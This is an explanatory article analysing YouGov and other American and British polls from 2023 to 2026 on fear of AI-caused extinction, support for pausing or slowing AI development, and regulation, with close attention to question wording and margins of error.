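# YouGov polls on AI extinction risk, a development pause and regulation

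## What did YouGov find after the 2023 letter calling for a pause?

Since April 2023, YouGov, a polling company that interviews people online, has asked Americans and Britons whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, whether developers should pause or slow down, and whether governments should regulate the technology. In the earliest of these polls, 46% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race, and 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Within two weeks, YouGov and another research group had both asked again in different words. Support for a pause fell, but the level of concern held steady, at least when the question kept the word "concerned".

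### The letter and the panel

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, prompted the poll. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, called on AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts could audit. Most AI work would continue, since the letter concerned only the race toward ever-larger models. The institute dates the letter 22 March 2023, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*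 (2023). YouGov began polling on 3 April.

YouGov polls an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, rather than telephoning random members of the public. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, anyone can join, members earn points worth small sums of money, and the company chooses whom to invite to each survey.

For many of its surveys, YouGov uses a procedure called sample matching to make its panel represent the country (YouGov 2026). The company first draws a random "target sample" from a high-quality government survey such as the American Community Survey. It doesn't contact these people but uses each one as a template, such as a woman of a certain age, race, education and voting record. For each template, YouGov finds the panelist with the smallest total difference across all the characteristics, some of which count more than others. It then weights the answers so that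 people from groups still underrepresented in the sample count for more. In a recent academic poll on the same panel, UMass Lowell (2026) started with 1,286 complete interviews, removed 194 for poor quality, and dropped another 92 in matching to reach 1,000.

YouGov openly states that its method assumes panelists and non-panelists who are alike on every characteristic used for matching would also, on average, give the same answers. Past election results offer a check on this assumption for voting intention, but no such check exists for opinions about human extinction.

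Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which is the most that a sample's result would usually differ from the population's by chance alone. If 45% of a sample approve of a president and the margin is 3 points, approval in the population probably lies between 42% and 48%. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, but it doesn't account for wording effects or order effects, both of which were at issue in April 2023. Wording effects are changes in the answers caused by how a question is phrased, and order effects are changes caused by the questions asked before it.

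### The poll of 3 April

YouGov asked 20,810 American adults three questions. With a sample that large, the margin of sampling error is below one percentage point, so any serious doubt about the results has to be about the questions themselves.

YouGov first asked how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people (*How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will*, 2023). Of those polled, 57% thought this was likely, and another 6% thought it had already happened.

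In *More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter calling on* (2023), YouGov first told people that the leaders who signed the letter wanted researchers worldwide to pause certain large-scale AI systems for at least six months, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity.'" It then asked whether respondents would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In total, 69% supported a pause, 41% strongly and 28% moderately, while 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

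The last possibility in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) was that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the respondents, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% were not sure.

Critics objected at once, on social media and in the press. The pause question cited a thousand technology leaders in favor and no one against. Few people can have thought about the proposal for long by 3 April, and respondents who had never heard of it learned of it as something that experts wanted and no one disputed. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalog that its editors have kept updating, attaches a warning to the 69% that respondents had just read a message in favor of pausing. The order of the questions was also a worry, because people reached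 the extinction question straight after reading about "profound risks", which may have primed them to say that they were concerned.

A third objection is that the word "concerned" is ambiguous. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, point out that respondents can take the question to be about how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious it makes them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may still answer "very concerned" because everyone would die. Someone else may think extinction quite likely but too far off to be concerned about. The 46% therefore cannot be read as the share of Americans who expect AI to end humanity, or as the share who are anxious about it.

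### The follow-up poll

YouGov responded to some of this criticism within days. From 7 to 11 April it interviewed 1,000 adult citizens, with a margin of error of about 3 points. It dropped the question about superhuman intelligence and moved the question about a pause after those on extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end within the next 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years, and how concerned people were about this, whatever the cause. It then asked about AI and eight other possible causes of extinction. For AI, it asked how likely this was, then asked only those who had not answered "impossible" how concerned they were, so nobody had to accept the premise in order to answer.

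The share concerned about AI causing human extinction was 46% again, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. One in ten said it was impossible for AI to end the human race. By AI Impacts' count, the share who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47%, so the new format seems to have shifted answers from "not sure" to "not concerned".

The second 46% shows that the first did not depend on the preamble about "profound risks", since this time respondents had not yet seen it. The order of the questions may still have mattered, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have canceled out. Screening and a list of other dangers might have lowered concern about AI, while a string of questions about the end of humanity might have raised it.

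AI ranked fifth in concern among nine possible causes of human extinction. 66% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about a world war. Next came a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%), AI (46%), an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). Some of this probably reflects a general readiness to express concern, since a quarter of respondents were concerned about aliens and one in ten about all nine causes. But 17% were concerned about none of them, and the spread from 25% to 66% shows that most respondents distinguished between the dangers.

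YouGov also asked how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity, and the answers support the complaint about the word "concerned". The two measures were close for AI, which 44% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were concerned about. They differed more for an act of God, which 62% called likely but only 42% were concerned about, presumably because many believers expect God to end the world and are at peace with the idea. AI also ranked lower on likelihood than on concern, ahead of only infertility (36%) and aliens.

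At the start of the interview, before YouGov had named any cause, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI causing it. These results seem inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by AI should also be concerned about extinction in general. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the common error of judging a specific event to be more probable than the broader event that contains it. Naming a cause people can picture, such as nuclear war or a rogue machine, prompts concern that the abstract general question does not.

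The gap is only 3 points for AI, which would be weak evidence on its own, but it is 23 points for nuclear weapons. Calling this the conjunction fallacy may be slightly too severe, because that is an error about probability and the question was about concern. A person can sensibly find one particular way for humanity to end more disturbing than the general idea of its ending. People may also simply have become more engaged with the subject as the interview went on. In any case, part of the 46% is a result of being asked, since it includes people who had not volunteered any concern about extinction a few minutes earlier.

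Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Much of this gap has little to do with AI, since the young were also far more concerned about extinction in general (62% against 29%). People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were more concerned than people who never did (63% against 37%). If people who join online panels use AI more than demographically similar people outside them, the 46% figure is probably too high. But Elsey and Moss found in their own online sample that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI, where there was any difference, which would make the figure too low. These comparisons don't settle the direction of the bias, and they don't include people who are never online.

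### The wording experiment

YouGov ended the follow-up poll with a small experiment, randomly assigning each respondent one of three versions of the pause question. The plain version asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, with no preamble. The original version repeated the text of 3 April. In the two-sided version, YouGov added that critics thought the letter "overstated risks" and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

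Support was 57% and opposition 22% with the plain version, 61% and 19% with the original, and 60% and 20% with the two-sided one. In the tables that YouGov released separately, both figures for the plain version are a point higher, at 58% and 23%. YouGov concluded that question wording "seems to have little effect here, at least for the wording tested."

The numbers allow a weaker conclusion than that. With 1,000 people split three ways, about 333 saw each version. In a comparison of two such groups the sampling errors of both count, and the margin on the difference between 57% and 61% is

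1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) ≈ 0.075,

or about 7 and a half points. The observed difference was 4 points. The true effect of citing the thousand technology leaders could therefore lie anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 11. Weighting widens the range further. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a poll of 2,000 citizens in June, the published margin was 2.6 points where a simple random sample of that size would have had 2.2. The same inflation would take the 7 and a half points to nearly 9. So the experiment rules out a very large wording effect, say 15 points. It could easily have missed one of 5 or 6, which would be a respectable effect by the standards of survey research.

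More puzzlingly, support for the original wording fell from 69% in the 3 April poll to 61% in the poll a few days later, while opposition rose from 13% to 19%. That 8-point difference in support is twice as large as the one between the plain and original wordings. Chance is unlikely to account for all of it, since the margin of error for a group of 333 is 5 or 6 points.

YouGov notes that it conducted the first poll shortly after the letter came out, and a burst of sympathetic news coverage may have lifted support for a few days. Critics of the letter also had another week to make their case before the second poll. Later data fit these explanations only loosely. When YouGov asked the plain question again in June, 56% were in favor and 20% opposed, almost exactly the April result. If support was fading with the news, it had stopped by the second week of April.

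The two polls also differed in their design. One covered all adults and the other only citizens. The 3 April poll had three questions, like the quick topical surveys that YouGov runs on most weekdays and weights by age, gender, race, education and party. YouGov also weighted the longer poll by voter registration, turnout and past presidential vote. The pause question followed a question about machines outsmarting people on 3 April, and a long series on the end of humanity in the follow-up. Support for a pause was lower in the follow-up, although questions about extinction might be expected to raise it. Perhaps a list with nuclear war at the top made AI look like a lesser danger. YouGov did not randomize the order, so it is impossible to say how much of the 8-point difference came from it. The plain wording, which drew 56% or 57% support in two separate polls, is the safer guide to the level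 of support.

Even that figure measures support for a vaguer proposal than the letter's. The institute wanted to stop the training of models above a certain level, with verification and, if necessary, government intervention. YouGov asked about pausing "some kinds" of development and did not specify who would pause or whether anyone would enforce it.

### The Rethink Priorities replication

On 14 April Elsey and Moss set out to test whether YouGov's results would hold with different questions and a different pool of respondents. They recruited 2,523 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed two attention checks. They used a statistical model, rather than matching, to estimate how each kind of person answers, given age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. They then combined the estimates,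 weighting each by how common that kind of person is in the population.

They worded their pause question more cautiously than YouGov had, attributing the letter to "some" technology leaders rather than a thousand and briefly giving the opposing view of other technology leaders. They estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% who did not know.

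Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral framing may explain the lower support. The neutral answer option in their poll may also explain some of it. YouGov's respondents could choose "not sure" but had no midpoint between support and opposition, and some of those who chose the midpoint in the Rethink Priorities poll would have leaned toward support in YouGov's. One way to allow for this is to look only at the people who took a side.

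| Poll (2023) | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its signers' fears | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its signers' fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, the fears and the critics | 60% | 20% | 75% |
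| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov, 1–5 June | Nothing | 56% | 20% | 74% |

On this measure, the gap between Rethink Priorities and YouGov's two-sided version shrinks from 9 points to 8, so the missing midpoint cannot be the main reason for the gap unless it mostly drew in weak supporters. The framing, the panel and the estimation method are other possible reasons. But in every row, supporters outnumber opponents by at least two to one.

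Elsey and Moss found no clear difference between the parties on the pause, but men were less supportive than women. The oldest respondents appeared to be the most supportive, even though they were the least inclined to think extinction by AI at all likely, so fear of extinction cannot be the only reason for support. Support also rose with how much harm people expected from AI in general and how much they worried about it. 70% wanted a federal agency to oversee AI much as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines, and 21% did not.

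The two pollsters got different results on extinction. YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity without setting a time limit, so respondents could have the distant future in mind, and 44% said "somewhat" or "very" likely. Elsey and Moss asked about fixed periods, and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The answer scales also differed, so the time limits don't explain the whole gap.

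They also asked people to name the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 42%, a pandemic had 8%, and AI came last of the five named causes with 4%. This can be consistent with AI's fifth place out of nine and the 46% who were concerned, because the two questions measure different things. If AI were everyone's second choice, it would score zero on a question that allows only one answer. Rethink Priorities acknowledged in reply to readers that asking people to rate each cause might have produced a different ranking.

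Finally, to get around the ambiguity of "concerned", Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves or on society. The figures were much lower than YouGov's, even though the question covered far more than extinction. Some 27% did not worry at all, 44% worried only a little, 21% a fair amount, and about 8% a lot or nearly all the time. Elsey and Moss had no comparable figures for other issues, and many people may worry just as little about nuclear war day to day. They regarded their results as preliminary because surveys on a subject this new to most respondents can collect "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot when asked.

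## How has worry about extinction changed in the United States and Britain?

In the United States, concern that AI will end humanity fell after 2023 and then recovered. YouGov has asked Americans the same question since April 2023, when 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 36% at the end of 2024 and rose to 45% by April 2026. Although the overall share was almost the same in April 2026 as in April 2023, older adults and liberals had become more concerned, while the youngest adults seem to have become less so. In Britain, YouGov has used several questions. Worry there clearly rose between 2022 and 2023, but the later trend is harder to follow.

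### The American series

| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

In November 2023 YouGov (2023) found 18% very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned. That total was 3 points below April's, a drop about as large as chance alone could produce. Concern was lowest a year later, at 36%, according to Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary for the marketing site MarketingProfs. YouGov put it at 37% in March 2025, and YouGov (2025) found 43% three months later.

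Each of these later polls has a margin of error of about 4 points. For the rise from 36% to 43%, the margin on the difference between the two polls would be

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,112) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 points, if these were simple random samples. Weighting widens that to a little over 5, judging by the April 2026 poll, where YouGov (2026) gave a margin of 3.8 points instead of 3.0. The 7-point rise is still larger than chance would usually produce. The 7-point fall between November 2023 and the end of 2024 also passes this test. The 2-point rise since June 2025 does not.

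Another reason the fall is slightly less certain than the rise is that the poll format changed. The November 2023 figure comes from a one-day poll of adults, whereas the polls from March 2025 onward were longer surveys of adult citizens, who also rated a list of other dangers from AI. In April 2026, the extinction question was the last of 30 about AI, after questions on deepfakes, machine consciousness and the military use of deadly force. Those earlier questions may have affected people's answers. This is less of a problem for the rise between March 2025 and April 2026, because those polls used the same format.

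The share of people who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 49% in March 2025 to 38% in April 2026. This 11-point drop was larger than the 8-point rise in concern because the share who were "not sure" also grew, reaching 18%. Some people seem to have lost confidence that AI won't end humanity without becoming concerned that it will.

The share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 63% in April 2023 to 60% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026. A growing belief in superhuman AI therefore doesn't explain the recovery in concern about extinction. Concern probably rose at least partly because people came to view AI more negatively in general. According to YouGov, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society grew from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April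 2026. Between March and June 2025, the shares who were "very concerned" about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by 5 points. But between December 2024 and March 2025, the public became more negative about AI's social effects without becoming more concerned about extinction.

Extinction drew less concern than any of the wider social harms YouGov asked about. The April 2026 poll covered 15 of these harms and showed each respondent ten at random. Concern ranged from 81% for deepfakes and the loss of privacy to 65% for the reinforcement of social biases, 20 points above the figure for extinction. The gap between deepfakes and extinction was wider among people who were very concerned, at 63% for deepfakes and 18% for the end of the human race. Concern about one's own work was less common than concern about extinction, with 36% of employed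 people concerned about losing their job, or some of their hours or pay, because of AI.

### Who is concerned

In the follow-up poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later, the figures were 43% and 44%. Age groups in polls of this size are small, so a change within one has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The 17-point drop among the younger group and the 14-point rise among the older group both exceed that.

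Some of the change may come from the order of the questions. In 2023 YouGov asked first about extinction from any cause, a worry much more common among the young, whereas in 2026 the preceding questions were about AI itself. Still, the latest tables no longer show extinction by AI to be mainly a young person's worry.

Other groups differ more in intensity than in overall concern. In April 2026, 47% of Hispanic, 45% of Black and 43% of white Americans were concerned, but 27%, 25% and 14% respectively were very concerned. People without a college degree were also more likely than graduates to be very concerned (20% versus 14%). Familiarity with AI didn't seem to reassure people in late 2024, when Nanji reported that 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about it were concerned.

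The political split is newer. In the summer of 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a report by the Florida radio station WIOD on a YouGov survey of registered voters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

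The 19-point rise among liberals is hard to attribute to chance, because the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points even if YouGov had interviewed only 300 liberals each time. The 1-point change among conservatives is too small to be meaningful by itself, so the split comes entirely from liberals becoming more concerned.

It is less clear when this happened. In April 2026, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The 4-point gap between the two parties is well within the margin of error for groups of that size. A few weeks earlier, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. That question also covers nuclear weapons and any other technology, so it is only a loose guide to opinion about AI.

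By late September the parties were far apart on the broader question of how serious AI's risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks "very serious", compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The split may have opened over the summer of 2026. Or it may have been growing for longer among people who call themselves liberal, without showing in the party figures because many Democrats are moderates.

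On one question, the party difference seems to reverse. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 18% of Republicans chose "robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 12% of Democrats. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and Democrats were also much more likely to choose a pandemic. A Democrat who picked those two and nuclear war had no choice left for AI, so the result is better evidence of the parties' divide over climate change than of which party worries more about AI.

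### Britain

YouGov has asked Britons the same pick-three question since 2016, when 5% chose robots or AI. The share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% in the next results, published 15 months later (YouGov, 2023). AI was the only cause on the list whose share rose over that period. If each poll had at least 1,000 respondents, chance would rarely account for more than 3 or 4 points of that 10-point rise.

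In the meantime, ChatGPT had made AI familiar to the public, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published a statement by prominent researchers that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, responded that the government was looking at the issue "very carefully". The British figure therefore dates from a period of intense coverage, much like the first American ones.

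Britons were no more pessimistic about humanity's prospects overall than the year before, with only around one in ten expecting an extinction event in their lifetime. They seem to have changed their minds about which dangers were most likely, though AI remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). When YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind about AI, 17% said it was the technology's apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday matters such as jobs.

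The share who said the government should be making realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI did rise, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. The 2023 figure put AI level with volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, and just ahead of meteorites (62%). Much of this growth came before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone named AI as a likely cause of extinction. It is easy to agree that the government should have a plan, and for many people agreeing probably doesn't reflect any strong expectation of disaster.

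Americans gave very similar answers to the pick-three question in August 2025, with 16% choosing AI and 55% choosing nuclear war. The polls were taken two years apart, so they can't show that opinion in the two countries moved together, but they don't suggest that one public is much more worried than the other.

In December 2025 YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. This included 29% who were very concerned and 45% who were somewhat concerned (the parts don't add up to 75% because of rounding), while 20% were not concerned. The 75% is not comparable with the 17% from 2023 because the questions differed. In 2023 respondents could choose only three causes of extinction, so choosing AI meant leaving out another cause. Respondents in 2025 could express any level of concern about AI, and the question was about a "threat", which might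 fall well short of extinction.

YouGov changed the question again on 10 September 2026. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording is blunter about the outcome and does not cover feelings, although people can disagree about how probable something must be to count as realistic. That month, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry about the technology's effects. Because the question has changed so often, Britain has no equivalent of the American series on concern.

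### Why the figures run from 16% to 73%

American polls between August 2025 and September 2026 produced very different estimates of how many people fear or expect extinction by AI. The highest estimate comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released on 30 September. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a much lower estimate from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. YouGov's results, including its polls with Yahoo and with The Economist, cover most of the range.

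| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, late 2025 | AI will someday destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
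| Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | 22% agree |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likely causes of extinction, from a list | 16% chose AI |

Quinnipiac asked about a weaker claim than YouGov did. To be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, a person need only think that the danger exists, whereas YouGov asked about AI actually ending the human race. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving these people out of both polls narrows the gap in concern from 28 points to 20, with 54% concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's. The remaining gap reflects the wording, the five months between the polls and any differences in method.

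Most of those 20 points are probably due to the wording. About three-quarters of people also agreed that AI "could" threaten humanity in YouGov's American poll of summer 2023 and in its British poll of December 2025. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore in line with earlier answers to this kind of question and isn't good evidence that worry has surged since the spring. It does confirm, from a pollster other than YouGov, that a large majority of Americans take the possibility seriously. Many of them may be thinking of people misusing AI, since 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

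Questions about likelihood avoid the ambiguity of "concerned", but the answers are no more stable. Both polls asked whether something was likely, yet the Yahoo/YouGov poll found 53% and Jain reports 27%, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Jain's poll was limited to registered voters, and some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean a ruined civilization with survivors, which they would find easier to believe in than extinction. The time frame may matter too, because "someday" allows for centuries, and Elsey and Moss got much lower figures in 2023 when they set deadlines.

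The Economist/YouGov poll measured something closer to certainty about extinction than worry. From 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov showed 1,604 adult citizens (sample size from Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*) five statements about AI without naming their sources. One, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any human. While 22% agreed with this, 50% disagreed.

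Yudkowsky's claim rules out survival through luck or a safe design. Someone who thought humanity had a 30% chance of dying out after the invention of superintelligence would be very worried but would still have to disagree with the claim. YouGov concluded from the result that "most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat", which doesn't follow. Half of Americans rejected the idea that extinction is guaranteed if superintelligence is invented, and more than a quarter took neither side.

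The 22% is still a substantial number for such an extreme claim, although it may be a little inflated because people in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Majorities agreed with the other four statements, which ranged from a papal warning that AI cannot know what love means (83%) to a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did (54%). The 50% who disagreed with the extreme claim are more meaningful because respondents were evidently willing to agree with most of what they read.

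Several other pollsters asked about AI in September 2026 and got results consistent with Quinnipiac's. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. All of these polls came out amid prominent warnings from within the industry, so some of the worry may have been a passing reaction to the news, as may also have been true of support for a pause in April 2023. Only repeating the same questions in a quieter month could show how much.

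## How much support is there for slowing or regulating AI?

Most Americans and Britons want AI developers to slow down and governments to regulate them more, under nearly every wording pollsters have tried. Headlines about these results often conflate four different proposals. A pause would temporarily halt some kinds of development, while a slower pace would let all of it continue. More regulation, as pollsters usually phrase it, could mean anything from labels on AI-generated pictures to licenses for laboratories, whereas a specific law or ban is a single rule. About three-quarters of Americans want more regulation in general, but only 40% oppose the federal government blocking state AI laws. In Britain, 87% support a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe, and 60% support a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

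### A pause

YouGov's plainest question in April 2023 found 57% of Americans in favor of a six-month pause and 22% against. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults a newer version between 30 July and 4 August 2025. It told them that "some experts" had proposed temporarily halting work on AI that does most tasks better than people, and resuming only under stronger regulations. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% supported the proposal, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. Among people who took a side, 81% were in favor, compared with 72% for YouGov's plain wording. Support may have grown between the two polls, but Verasight's wording may also have raised the figure, because it cited experts on only one side, much as YouGov's first poll had.

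In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organized the 2023 letter, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Such a pause has no end date and could last far longer than six months, yet it drew slightly more support than YouGov's plain question did. People probably respond more to the reason for a pause than to its length.

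In the same survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The two shares total well over 100%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a third of respondents supported both. It seems more likely that many of them were expressing a general wish for caution than that they wanted a pause now and slow development afterwards, though that position would be consistent.

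CBS News, whose polling YouGov conducts, reported on 18 September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is consistent with the majorities for a pause, since a pause is temporary and "stop" may sound permanent. But some people who accept a pause when a pollster proposes one might choose a milder measure if offered one.

### A slower pace

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned the best-known early poll on the pace of AI development. The institute's announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), reports that 72% of the American voters YouGov surveyed preferred slowing AI development down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Voters also favored a federal agency to regulate AI by more than three to one, and Republicans favored one by two to one.

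The institute had an interest in these results and told policymakers they needed to act on them. Its announcement is also inconsistent, giving the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. Later polls for news organizations and research centers still show a similar lean, although their questions were about whether AI is moving too fast rather than what anyone should do about it.

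In a poll for The Economist on 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found 65%. The share was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 59% in a January Fox News poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the most recent poll, conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in late September, it was 64% of adults, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

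| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these | "Too fast" among those who chose a pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

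The drop in the share answering "too fast", from 71% to 65% within May, probably wasn't a change of opinion. In the earlier YouGov poll, the three answers about pace add up to 100%, while in the later one about 12% of people gave none of them. Among those who chose a pace, the share answering "too fast" rose slightly.

AP-NORC's poll is a useful check on YouGov because NORC recruits its panel by random selection instead of letting people sign up. It interviewed 2,140 adults, by telephone as well as online, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Almost everyone chose one of the three answers, so the fairest comparison is with YouGov's 71% from early May. The AP-NORC figure is 7 points lower, a difference probably too large to be due to chance, but it is still nearly two-thirds of the public.

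Much of the difference is among Republicans, 68% of whom said "too fast" in YouGov's poll and 54% in AP-NORC's. Democrats gave almost the same answers in both (77% and 76%). If YouGov's panel simply attracted people wary of technology, Democrats should differ between the polls too. Republicans may instead have changed their minds between May and September, as President Trump argued against a slowdown, but this is only a guess because no pollster in the table asked the same question before and after.

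The age pattern is harder to explain because it differs between polls. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said "too fast", compared with 64% of those under 30. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older in the AP-NORC data.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

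By the time of the AP-NORC poll, the president and several AI companies were publicly disagreeing about the pace of AI. On 11 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access to the company's internal work and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also agreed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of AI development.

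Trump responded two days later, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen." He also dismissed the need for regulation, saying all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

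The industry was also divided. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI and put the responsibility for safety on each company. On 29 September, the day after AP-NORC finished interviewing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. He then announced that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed a voluntary accord involving internal and external reviews.

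A majority already answered "too fast" in January, so the executives' calls can't have created it. The calls may have persuaded some people of that view, and Trump's replies may have dissuaded others. His main argument, competition with China, does not seem to be most people's priority. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, although Republicans rated competing with China as more important than Democrats did.

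### More regulation, and who should do it

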